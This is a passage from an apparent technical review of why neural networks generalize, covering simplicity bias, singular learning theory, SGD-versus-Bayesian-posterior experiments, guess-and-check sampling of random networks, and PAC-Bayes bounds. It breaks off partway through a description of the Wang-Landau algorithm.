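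*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) uses a different measure of simplicity, the number of input bits that must change before the output does. For very wide ReLU networks that classify strings of n bits, the nearest string with a different classification from a given string is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits away. With 1,000 bits, that is nearly five. If bits are flipped at random, the average number of flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, the corresponding averages are one and two, however long the string is.

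Flipping a few input bits is unlikely to change the sign of a wide random network's output, because each bit has only a small effect. For an input of n bits, one flip changes the raw output by a random amount whose variance is at most 4/n of the output's variance. If successive changes are roughly independent, it takes at least about n/4 flips for them to add up to the size of the output, and only then is the sign likely to change. The proofs treat the network as a Gaussian process, which is exact only at infinite width. With other activation functions, the distances to a sign change grow with n in the same way, but for tanh they can be exponentially smaller in deep networks.

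Every function that changes this slowly has low Kolmogorov complexity, but some functions with low Kolmogorov complexity change much faster. Parity has a very short program, yet flipping any single bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability is exponentially small in n, which puts it far below the upper bound. A short program is therefore not enough to make a function likely in these networks, which favour a particular kind of simplicity.

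### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approaches the same question through the geometry of parameter space. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose error is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines the same exponent for the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting. Halving a small ε multiplies the volume by about 2^−λ, so it takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters to within the smaller error, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains.

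Two parameters, w₁ and w₂, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, are enough to show how this works. The percentages are the share of settings with an error below ε for each of three error functions.

| Error | Where it is zero | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a point | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | a line | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
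| (w₁w₂)² | two crossing lines | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

When the error is w₁², the second parameter is free, and λ is half as large as when both parameters have to be near zero. In an ordinary model with N parameters, where the error curves upwards in every direction, λ is N/2, so 2λ can be thought of as an effective number of parameters. When the error is (w₁w₂)², either parameter can be free as long as the other is near zero. λ is still 1/2, but the logarithmic factor makes the volume shrink more slowly, largely because of the region where the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 cross.

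In a Bayesian model, more data has much the same effect as a smaller ε. Watanabe's results imply that, among solutions that fit equally well, those with the lowest λ eventually dominate the posterior. If one solution's λ is 10 lower than another's, each doubling of the data improves its relative odds by a factor of about 1,000. But λ only describes how fast the odds change. A solution with a low λ can still start with a small volume, and its advantage may not show without a great deal of data.

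### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind the perceptron theorem, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that simple functions need not take up more parameter volume, and that the theory therefore doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. Which functions a Bayesian model favours depends on its prior over the parameters and its parameter-function map. The theory's main theorems hold for a huge range of priors and maps, including ones that favour the wrong functions.

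Singular learning theory allows a more complex function to take up more parameter volume than a simpler one. For example, the model f(x) = u³ + vx has two parameters, u and v. If the only training example is that input 1 should give output 1, both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x fit, and the constant function is simpler. For the model's coefficients to be within 0.001 of those of f(x) = 1, u must lie in an interval about 0.00067 wide around 1. To get equally close to f(x) = x, u can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, because cubing a small number makes it much smaller. The requirement on v is equally strict in both cases, so f(x) = x has about 300 times the volume. It also has the lower learning coefficient, 2/3 compared with 1.

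Skalse's own example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials up to x⁴, whose coefficients are products of different numbers of parameters. It is arranged so that x⁴ has more free directions around it than a constant function does. (Strictly, the learning coefficient is the same for both if we compare whole functions, for the same reason that the line and the crossing lines in the table share a λ. The preference for x⁴ comes from the multiplicity.)

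Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, largely accepted the criticism in his replies. He separates the puzzle of how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all from the puzzle of why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thinks the theory comes close to solving the first but is far from solving the second. He also points out that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct setting *within a given model*, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity in the abstract. Since λ enters the formula for the expected error on new data, the second puzzle at least becomes the more definite question of why λ is low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this is a real step, but expects to learn more by studying the parameter-function map directly.

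Jesse Hoogland replied that the polynomial example is unrepresentative, because most of its redundancy is the same everywhere in parameter space. In a neural network, much of the redundancy is local and depends on the function. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the join between them can slide without changing the function. A straighter graph has more of these joins, so the parameters of a simpler function can vary in more ways without changing it.

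Another commenter similarly argued that if a network with three hidden units could have generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and therefore a whole family of ways to fit them. Skalse thinks both ideas are probably right about neural networks, but they depend on how the networks are parameterized. Singular learning theory provides a way to measure volume near a solution, but the link to simplicity has to come from facts about the architecture.

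Skalse's preferred explanation has a similar gap, as one commenter pointed out. It relies on the parameter-function map being exponentially biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. But the upper bound of Dingle and colleagues applies to any simple map, including polynomial models that generalize badly. To explain why neural networks generalize better, we need to know why fewer of the simple functions we care about have parameter volumes far below the bound. Theorems like those of De Palma and colleagues partly explain this by identifying which simple functions wide networks are biased towards.

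### When the simplest function takes over

In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) calculate how redundancy affects a network that keeps moving at random after it has found a good fit. They use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. After a long time, the probability that the network computes a given function depends on the function's error and on how many parameter settings produce it. The logarithm of that number acts as an entropy.

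Parameter volumes are hard to compare when the settings for one function extend to infinity. In the network f(x) = uvx, doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged, and we can repeat this forever. Portilheiro and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights, calculate the long-run distribution, and then let the penalty shrink to zero. In this limit, the entropy for f(x) = uvx is the same for every function. Under a fixed Gaussian, values of uv near zero have extra volume, but this advantage fades as the Gaussian widens. Redundancy alone is therefore not enough to create a bias, even when every function has infinitely many settings.

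In other networks, the entropy does favour some functions over others. When the parameters are two square matrices whose product is the function, it favours products that shrink some directions almost to zero and so are close to low-rank matrices. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it favours units with a small effect on the output. Changing the incoming weights of such a unit barely changes the function, so a large region of parameter space corresponds to a small range of functions. With ten inputs, halving a unit's effect multiplies the density of parameter settings around the resulting function by about 500.

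In deeper ReLU networks, this preference can destroy what the network has learned. If all the units in a layer are inactive, the network outputs zero whatever its other weights are, and this happens in a fixed share of all directions in parameter space. As the penalty weakens, the noise moves the weights further from the origin, where almost any function other than zero produces very large outputs and errors. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the zero function's probability therefore approaches one as the penalty vanishes, even if it fits the data badly. They call this "neural heat death". In 512 simulated runs of a network with three hidden layers and no penalty, more and more units became inactive over time and the error rose.

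The zero function is as simple as a function can be, so volume can favour simplicity so strongly that the network stops fitting its data. But the proof assumes that scaling up any nonzero function eventually makes the error grow without limit. This is true of squared error, but not of the usual classification loss once a network classifies every example correctly, because larger outputs then reduce the loss. The result also requires noise that never dies away. If we keep only functions that fit the training data exactly, as in guess and check, the zero function is excluded unless it fits them too. The noise in SGD also differs from Langevin noise, because its strength varies with direction and the network's position in parameter space.

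## Does training choose the same functions as random sampling?

SGD doesn't draw networks at random, so in principle it could favour functions that take up very little parameter volume. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), is the probability of getting f by drawing random parameters until the network fits S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random parameters. If the two are close, most of a trained network's preference for some functions over others was already in the prior.

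### Counting trained networks

The main experiment used a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which had to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST images. Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD as follows:

1. Choose 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and keep both sets fixed.
2. Draw random parameters and train the network until it labels every training image correctly, then stop.
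3. Write its labels for the 100 test images as a string of 100 bits. This string counts as the function.
4. Repeat with new random parameters and count how often each string appears.

They trained a million networks for the main comparison and usually between 10^4 and 10^6 for the others. All of these networks agree on the training images, so they can differ only in how they label the test images. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible ways to label the test images.

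### A Gaussian process in place of random networks

Almost no random network labels 10,000 images correctly, so Mingard and colleagues couldn't feasibly sample networks and keep the ones that fit. They instead calculated the posterior for the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. The network's outputs are Gaussian because each is the sum of very many small random contributions. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two different images are correlated. A table of the outputs' variances and correlations, called the kernel, describes the whole prior.

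Adding the training data then takes only algebra. Suppose the outputs for a training image and a test image both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the training output is 1, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the test output is positive with probability 98%. With a correlation of 0.2, that probability would be 58%. For 10,000 training images, the same calculation uses matrices. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples of the 100 test outputs from the resulting distribution and converted each sample to a bit string using the signs of the outputs.

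Even for a very wide network, this calculation differs slightly from guess and check, because it treats the labels as numbers, −1 and 1, that the outputs should match, while guess and check requires only the right sign. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained the networks with squared error on the same numbers, but stopped training once all the signs were right. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, they conditioned on the signs alone. That calculation has no exact solution, so they needed a second approximation.

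### How closely did they agree?

The posterior and SGD distributions over functions were very close. The mean test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each distribution.

SGD and the posterior both concentrated on the same tiny group of functions. For each common function, the probability under SGD and the probability under the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten. That is a close match, given that the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^−30.

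Functions with many test errors are too rare to appear in either sample, so Mingard and colleagues made up labellings with anywhere from 0 to 100 errors and calculated their posterior probabilities. The probabilities fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. Functions with many errors would dominate without such a steep fall, because over half of all labellings have between 47 and 53 errors and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer. Labellings with fewer errors also tended to be simpler, as measured by the critical sample ratio. Mingard and colleagues could not measure how often SGD finds the functions with many errors, but they conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way.

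### Other networks, optimizers and training sets

Four variants of SGD (Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta) also gave probabilities that correlated well with the posterior. So did convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, made the best function found more likely under both Adam and the posterior. The effect of an architectural change that improves generalization can therefore be detected before any training.

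The match was looser on data other than images. Mingard and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, to classify film reviews, and they describe the match there as "reasonable". On a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere, the mean error was 4.59% for Adam and 5.41% for the posterior. Both experiments used only 50 test examples.

As the MNIST training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, both distributions concentrated on fewer functions, and the correlation between them became much tighter.

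The details of training still affected the error. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size (the number of examples used for each step) from 32 to 512 raised the mean error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the steps four times larger then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or step size, so these differences must come from training. Anyone using the network would care about an error rate that more than doubles, but Mingard and colleagues reasonably call these second-order effects, because they affect how well a network generalizes and not whether it generalizes at all.

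### Two cases where the match breaks down

Similar error rates don't guarantee similar functions. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. On the main MNIST task, its mean error was 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD. But ten million samples from it missed functions that carried 22.5% of the posterior's probability and 34.2% of SGD's. The NTK put much of its probability on a single function with two test errors. Mingard and colleagues suspect the infinitely small steps are responsible but did not establish the cause.

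The NTK is about as accurate as the Gaussian process, yet it matches SGD much less well. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the match between the Gaussian process and SGD in the main experiment. This was a concern because any accurate classifier gets the easy images right and makes most of its mistakes on the hard ones, which might make any two accurate classifiers appear to agree.

Training and random sampling disagreed more seriously when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. The mean error, now on 50 test images, was 5.80% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. Training still found nearly all the functions that had high posterior probability, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at them. The other three quarters ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

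The proposed explanation is that random labels weaken the bias in the posterior. When some functions have vastly more volume than others, volume outweighs everything else that affects where SGD ends up, but the other influences matter more as the differences in volume shrink. This is plausible, but it means that SGD resembles random sampling only on data with a strong enough pattern. The resemblance may therefore be weaker on the many real datasets that contain wrong labels.

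### Why would SGD resemble random sampling at all?

For linear models, training can be shown to match random sampling exactly. Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights drawn from the same Gaussian, and suppose the only training example maps the input (1, 0) to 1. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The Bayesian posterior also fixes w₁ at 1 and leaves the distribution of w₂ unchanged, so each training run produces an exact sample from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues note that this reasoning extends to very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to a linear approximation throughout training.

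For other networks, they argue from geometry. If one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, its "basin of attraction" (the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it) is probably larger too. They compare this with the evolution of RNA, where a population tends to find the shapes that random sequences produce most often, even if rarer shapes would be fitter. Neither the argument nor the analogy proves anything about SGD, but both explain why SGD should match random sampling best when the differences in volume are enormous.

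A third argument comes from physics. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that, for a two-layer network, SGD with added random noise eventually samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior. The prior's variance is T/γ, where T is the strength of the noise and γ is the strength of the weight decay, so the prior depends on the training settings. This argument is unlikely to explain the MNIST result, because SGD can take extremely long to reach the posterior and the MNIST networks were trained only until they fitted the data.

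### Predicting trained networks from the prior

If training roughly samples the posterior, the prior alone should be enough to predict what trained networks will do. Mingard and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study of Boolean functions, using the two tanh networks whose priors they had measured, one with a weight spread of 1 and the other with 8.

If a function f gives the wrong output on a fraction ε(f) of all inputs, the probability that it fits m random training examples is about (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaged over training sets, the posterior is therefore roughly

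P(f|S) ∝ P(f) · (1 − ε(f))^m

With 64 training examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs survives with a probability of about 0.1%, and one that is wrong on half of them with a probability of about 5 × 10^−20. There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so the researchers grouped them by Lempel-Ziv complexity K:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) · average of (1 − ε)^m

The average is over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors, because these are by far the most likely to fit the training data. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

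They compared the predictions with networks trained from 1,000 random starting points, for three target functions and several training-set sizes. The predictions captured the main trends for both networks. This is impressive for such a crude formula, especially because the data term (1 − ε)^m is the same for both networks, so any predicted difference between them comes from the prior.

The test is also easy to pass, since it predicts how complex the learned functions will be but not which functions they are. In a separate check with squared error, Mingard and colleagues found that a Gaussian process closely matched the trained networks even though these had only 40 units per layer, so width seems to matter little at this level of detail.

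The prior also gives a limit on the error. P(S), the probability that a random network fits all m training examples, satisfies approximately

P(S) ≲ e^(−mε)

where ε is now the error on new data. If a random network fits 10,000 examples with a probability of 10^−100, this bound allows an error of at most about 2.3%. It applies to networks sampled from the posterior, but Valle Pérez and colleagues had already used a bound of this kind for networks trained with SGD on image datasets. The limits were fairly tight and rose as more of the training labels were random. This supports the comparison only indirectly, because SGD could respect the same limit while choosing different functions.

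### What can 100 test images show?

The agreement on 913 functions probably amounts to fewer than 913 separate successes. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is then approximately the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image, and most of these are close to 1. Ten doubtful images would be enough to produce 2^10 = 1,024 different labellings. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on the same few difficult images.

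The result on a small test set is still informative, as the NTK comparison shows, but it is weaker evidence about the functions as a whole, because networks that disagree on thousands of other images can still count as the same function. Larger test sets would separate them, but doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. The tasks also had only two classes, which limits the number of possible labellings. The researchers repeated the comparison with other small test sets and found similar agreement.

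The experiment is even weaker evidence about mechanisms. A lookup solution and a general rule can give the same labels on a small test set, so P_B and P_SGD could agree perfectly even if training produced one of the two mechanisms far more often than random sampling did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training and random sampling give similar answers on familiar kinds of data, but it can't show whether they produce similar internal procedures.

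### Feature learning and finite width

The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning. Its kernel is fixed before any data arrive, so training can't change which images it treats as similar. Training can change this in real networks, because they can learn new internal features, such as a detector for loops in handwritten digits. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in the 2023 preprint of the Boolean study that Bayesian Gaussian processes have no feature learning. In the published version, they suggested that feature learning helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

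The gap between a real network's posterior and the Gaussian process depends on the network's width. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (2026) cites proofs that, under suitable conditions, the gap for fully connected networks shrinks in proportion to 1/width. These proofs keep the training set fixed as the width grows, but the main MNIST experiment used about ten training images for every unit in a layer, so it isn't obvious that 1,024 units count as wide. Mingard and colleagues mention work by Florian Wenzel and others, who approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences from SGD.

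The limit also depends on how heavily the data are weighted. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) sampled the posterior of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on a step-shaped target. When the weight on the data increased in proportion to the width, the fixed-kernel approximation described the samples poorly. Under the standard weighting, the posterior had a different average and a much wider spread.

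A Bayesian account of feature learning is still possible, because infinitely wide networks don't have to have a fixed kernel. In "mean-field" networks, the outputs scale differently with width, so internal features can still adapt in the limit. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the infinitely wide posterior of these networks can learn a target from a polynomial amount of data exactly when some network of polynomial size can compute it accurately, where both polynomials are in the input size. This class of targets is much broader than one would expect from a fixed kernel, but the theorem is about the posterior, and SGD may not be able to reach all of these functions.

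### Does training forget its starting point?

If a network's preferences come from its random initialization, traces of that initialization might remain after training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, looked for such traces in ResNets, convolutional networks with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the initial weights by each of 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and kept everything else the same. They then measured the spread, which is the difference in mean test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

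With plain SGD, small steps and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 300 barely changed the spread in accuracy. Other ways of training reduced that spread sharply, as these results for a nine-layer ResNet show.

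| Training method | Spread, batch size 16 | Spread, batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A standard, well-tuned recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images removed the spread entirely at batch size 128. It also gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

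The smallest example of this effect is the network f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, trained to learn f(x) = x. If the training steps are infinitely small, a² − b² never changes. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, training ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, it ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Both networks learn the same function, but their final parameters depend on where they started. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially, and steps of finite size also change it slowly.

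Das and colleagues use this to estimate how fast the starting point stops mattering. For plain SGD with batch size b and learning rate η, they sum η²/b over the training steps. With weight decay of strength λ, they sum λη instead. The influence of the initial scale should fade once the total reaches about one. For SGD with small steps and a batch size of 128, the total is only about 0.012 after 5,000 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay that brought the total to 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 left less than one point. The formulas were derived for much simpler networks, but they fit these results well.

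Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the prior at initialization. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because changing the scale of the weights may hardly have changed the prior. Their networks use batch normalization, so doubling all the weights leading into a normalized layer leaves that layer's output the same. Even if the trained network doesn't depend on the scale of its initial weights, it could still have all the biases toward particular functions that come from its architecture.

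The results conflict with the sampling account for a different reason. If the prior over functions is nearly the same at every scale, so is the posterior. Yet the test accuracies from plain SGD with small steps differed by 26.5 points across scales, so SGD can't have sampled the same posterior in every run. The match Mingard and colleagues found between training and random sampling must therefore depend on a suitable starting scale and training method, as well as on the data.

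This also adds to the earlier worry about the tanh experiments, in which a wider weight distribution changed both the prior and the starting point. Mingard and colleagues ran the image versions of those experiments using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, the same as in the runs where Das and colleagues found the largest spreads. Some of the extra test error that Mingard and colleagues attributed to a weaker simplicity bias may have come from starting with large weights.

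## Do networks drawn at random until they fit the data generalize?

Leaving out training, as guess and check does, is the cleanest way to separate the effects of parameter volume from those of training. If the networks found this way do well on new data, the prior must be the reason. The close match between SGD and the posterior on MNIST suggests that they should do well, but that posterior was computed with an approximation that assumes infinite width. Direct tests on real networks have had to use much smaller training sets.

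### A guarantee from the number of guesses

A random network fits all m training examples with probability P(S), or p for short. The approximate limit p ≲ e^(−mε) comes from counting guesses. Guess and check tries about 1/p networks before it stops. A network with error ε on new data fits m random examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). So among 1/p networks, we expect at most e^(−mε)/p to fit the data despite an error of ε or more. This number drops below one when ε exceeds ln(1/p)/m, so the error of the network we end up with is probably not much larger than that.

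The argument is a little too quick, because the number of guesses depends on the training set. PAC-Bayes theory makes it rigorous (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Its bounds cover any method that picks a network at random after seeing the data, and they get weaker the further the method's distribution moves from the prior. For guess and check, this distance is exactly ln(1/p), because conditioning on the data multiplies the probability of every fitting network by 1/p. A standard version of the bound is

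average error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / m

The average is over all networks that guess and check might return, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set.

If p = 2^−1000, m = 10,000 and the confidence is 95% (δ = 0.05), the first logarithm is about 693 and the second about 12, so the error is at most about 7%. Nobody could ever run guess and check with such a small p, but the bound is still useful because 1,000 bits is only a tenth of the information in 10,000 two-class labels. If the labels are random, p averages 2^−10,000 and the bound is typically at least 69%, which guarantees nothing because even coin flips have an error of only 50%.

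More data improves the bound only if ln(1/p) grows more slowly than m. If p fell to 2^−2000 at 20,000 examples, the bound would stay at about 7%.

### When a narrow network produced the labels

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, give a condition under which p stops falling. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels and that guess and check draws a wider "student" with the same number of layers. Let q be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. Such a student fits every training set the teacher could label, so p can never fall below q. They prove that

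m = (ln(1/q) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for a single draw to have an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. This is slightly stronger than a bound on the average error.

The estimate of q assumes that each weight is drawn from a fixed set of equally likely values, including zero. A student with one hidden layer and no bias terms computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value in the set.

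For example, suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight has four possible values, so it takes two bits to specify. The student's 101,000 weights then take 202,000 bits. To copy the teacher, only the 500 weights coming into the five copied units and the 1,000 outgoing weights have to take particular values. These 1,500 weights take 3,000 bits, so q is at least 2^−3000, and about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. A classical bound based on all the student's weights would require about 2.8 million.

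This turns the argument about spare units into a theorem, though the number of parameters that must be zero to switch those units off depends on the network's design. In deeper networks, isolating each spare unit takes many zero weights, and the total grows with the product of the teacher's and student's widths. If each unit also has a single multiplier that can switch it off, the total grows only in proportion to the student's width.

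Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, the share of networks with a large error among those that fit the data shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. With 60,000 examples in the case above, it is almost certain that fewer than one in 10^66 of the students that fit the data would have an error above 5%. A training algorithm that generalized badly on such data would have to be strongly biased toward a tiny part of the parameter space.

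The weak point is the teacher, because no known network has zero test error even on MNIST, so nobody knows how large the teacher for a real dataset would have to be. The researchers calculate that the bound would match the roughly 25% error of ResNet50 (a standard image network) on ImageNet only if the teacher's layers were at most about 5% as wide as that network's, which gives the teacher about 159,000 parameters in total. Such a teacher may exist, but ordinary training might not be able to find it. The researchers also extend the theorem to teachers that make some mistakes, but this version needs far more data for small errors.

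For continuous weights, the proof can't rely on exact zeros, so it assumes instead that the training examples lie some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch on or off. In simulations with Gaussian data, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, and the resulting bound was no better than the one for weights restricted to a fixed set of values.

Yakir Berchenko's *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) contains a related argument about randomly drawn trees that learn Boolean functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the earlier paper's "naive algorithm" as equivalent to guess and check. In both theories, random draws produce a simple target function relatively often, so the search ends after fewer guesses and a bad tree or network has fewer chances to fit the data by luck.

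### The first experiments

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) ran guess and check on real images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 using 2 to 32 training images. It was large enough to fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, yet guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

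They explained this with the volume hypothesis, the claim that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. (The name also has other uses. Scherlis and Belrose apply it to the claim that, apart from the loss, relative volumes mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. Random sampling alone can't settle that claim.)

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. Whether a network generalizes well depends on the target function, so the same region of parameter space can be good for one target and bad for another, whereas the prior over functions doesn't depend on the target. A result from Teney and colleagues supports this view. They reproduced the guess-and-check findings with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with their network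 that has no preference for low frequencies. A low training loss is therefore not enough for good generalization if the prior doesn't favour suitable functions.

Guess and check matched SGD only when Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses. Larger weights alone can lower the cross-entropy loss of a network that already fits the data, so the team rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before calculating the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by loss. In their slides, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses.

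This qualification is serious because the volume hypothesis concerns all the networks that fit the data, and most of those have a higher loss than SGD's. The bins show only whether SGD adds anything beyond reaching a low loss. Chiang and colleagues also tried other gradient-free searches, such as changing one parameter at a time, with larger training sets and more classes. The networks these found generalized about as well as SGD's, but the researchers note that this isn't direct evidence about volume, since a step-by-step search can have biases of its own.

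### Was SGD handicapped?

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network and produce large outputs. The loss is therefore already tiny by the time the network fits the training images, and the gradients are too small for SGD to improve the network further.

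They produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all fitting the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With weights drawn as Chiang and colleagues drew them, average accuracy on the test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialization, a standard recipe that scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, as expected for a ReLU network.

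Typical random networks misclassified 17.2% of the test images, while well-trained ones misclassified 3.7%. The prior brings the error rate well below the 50% expected from chance, but SGD removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors.

The researchers then ran SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks made no training errors, but their loss was still above zero, so SGD could still change them. In almost all cases their test accuracy improved, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the usual way. So some networks that fit the data are as good as those SGD finds, but they fill only a small part of the volume, contrary to the strong form of the volume hypothesis.

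Peleg and Hein also object to how networks are sorted into loss bins. Rescaling by the size of the weights is acceptable for networks of the same shape, but it can mislead when the widths differ, because weights of the same total size can make the output change more or less steeply. They instead divide the output by its steepest slope at any training or test image. Within the same loss bin, wider guess-and-check networks had higher test accuracy under the original scaling but lower accuracy under the new one. Because the choice of scaling can reverse the result, average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on scaling, is the safer measure. Well-initialized networks trained with SGD for a single pass through the data still generalized better than guess-and-check networks with comparable losses.

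These experiments used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. The theory guarantees nothing at this size. With 16 examples, the confidence term in the PAC-Bayes bound alone allows an error of 36%, before counting ln(1/p). Peleg and Hein's result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, and random networks might still catch up with more data.

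### Support from larger datasets

To go further, researchers have to estimate volumes in parameter space without waiting for random draws to fit the data. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. They treated a network's parameters like the positions of particles and estimated how much parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. Their training sets ranged from about 40 to 2,500 examples.

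"Entropy" here means the logarithm of parameter volume, not the evenness of a function's outputs. The high-entropy states at a given training loss are the ones that random sampling would usually find. In many of the tasks, these states performed at least as well as networks from carefully tuned SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study that used the same idea, also found that maximum-entropy networks were much more accurate on test data than typically trained ones.

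Peleg and Hein found the opposite. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, so they set out to test the amounts in between.

### Counting networks with a random walk

They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, so parameter volume can be measured by counting settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A network drawn at random from those that fit all the training data would typically have the test accuracy Q at which g(1, Q) is largest.

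For networks with tens of thousands of weights, it is impossible to check every setting. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy, estimates g with a random walk:

1. Start at some setting of the weights, with the estimate g = 1 for every pair of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights at random and measure the new training and test accuracies.
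3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
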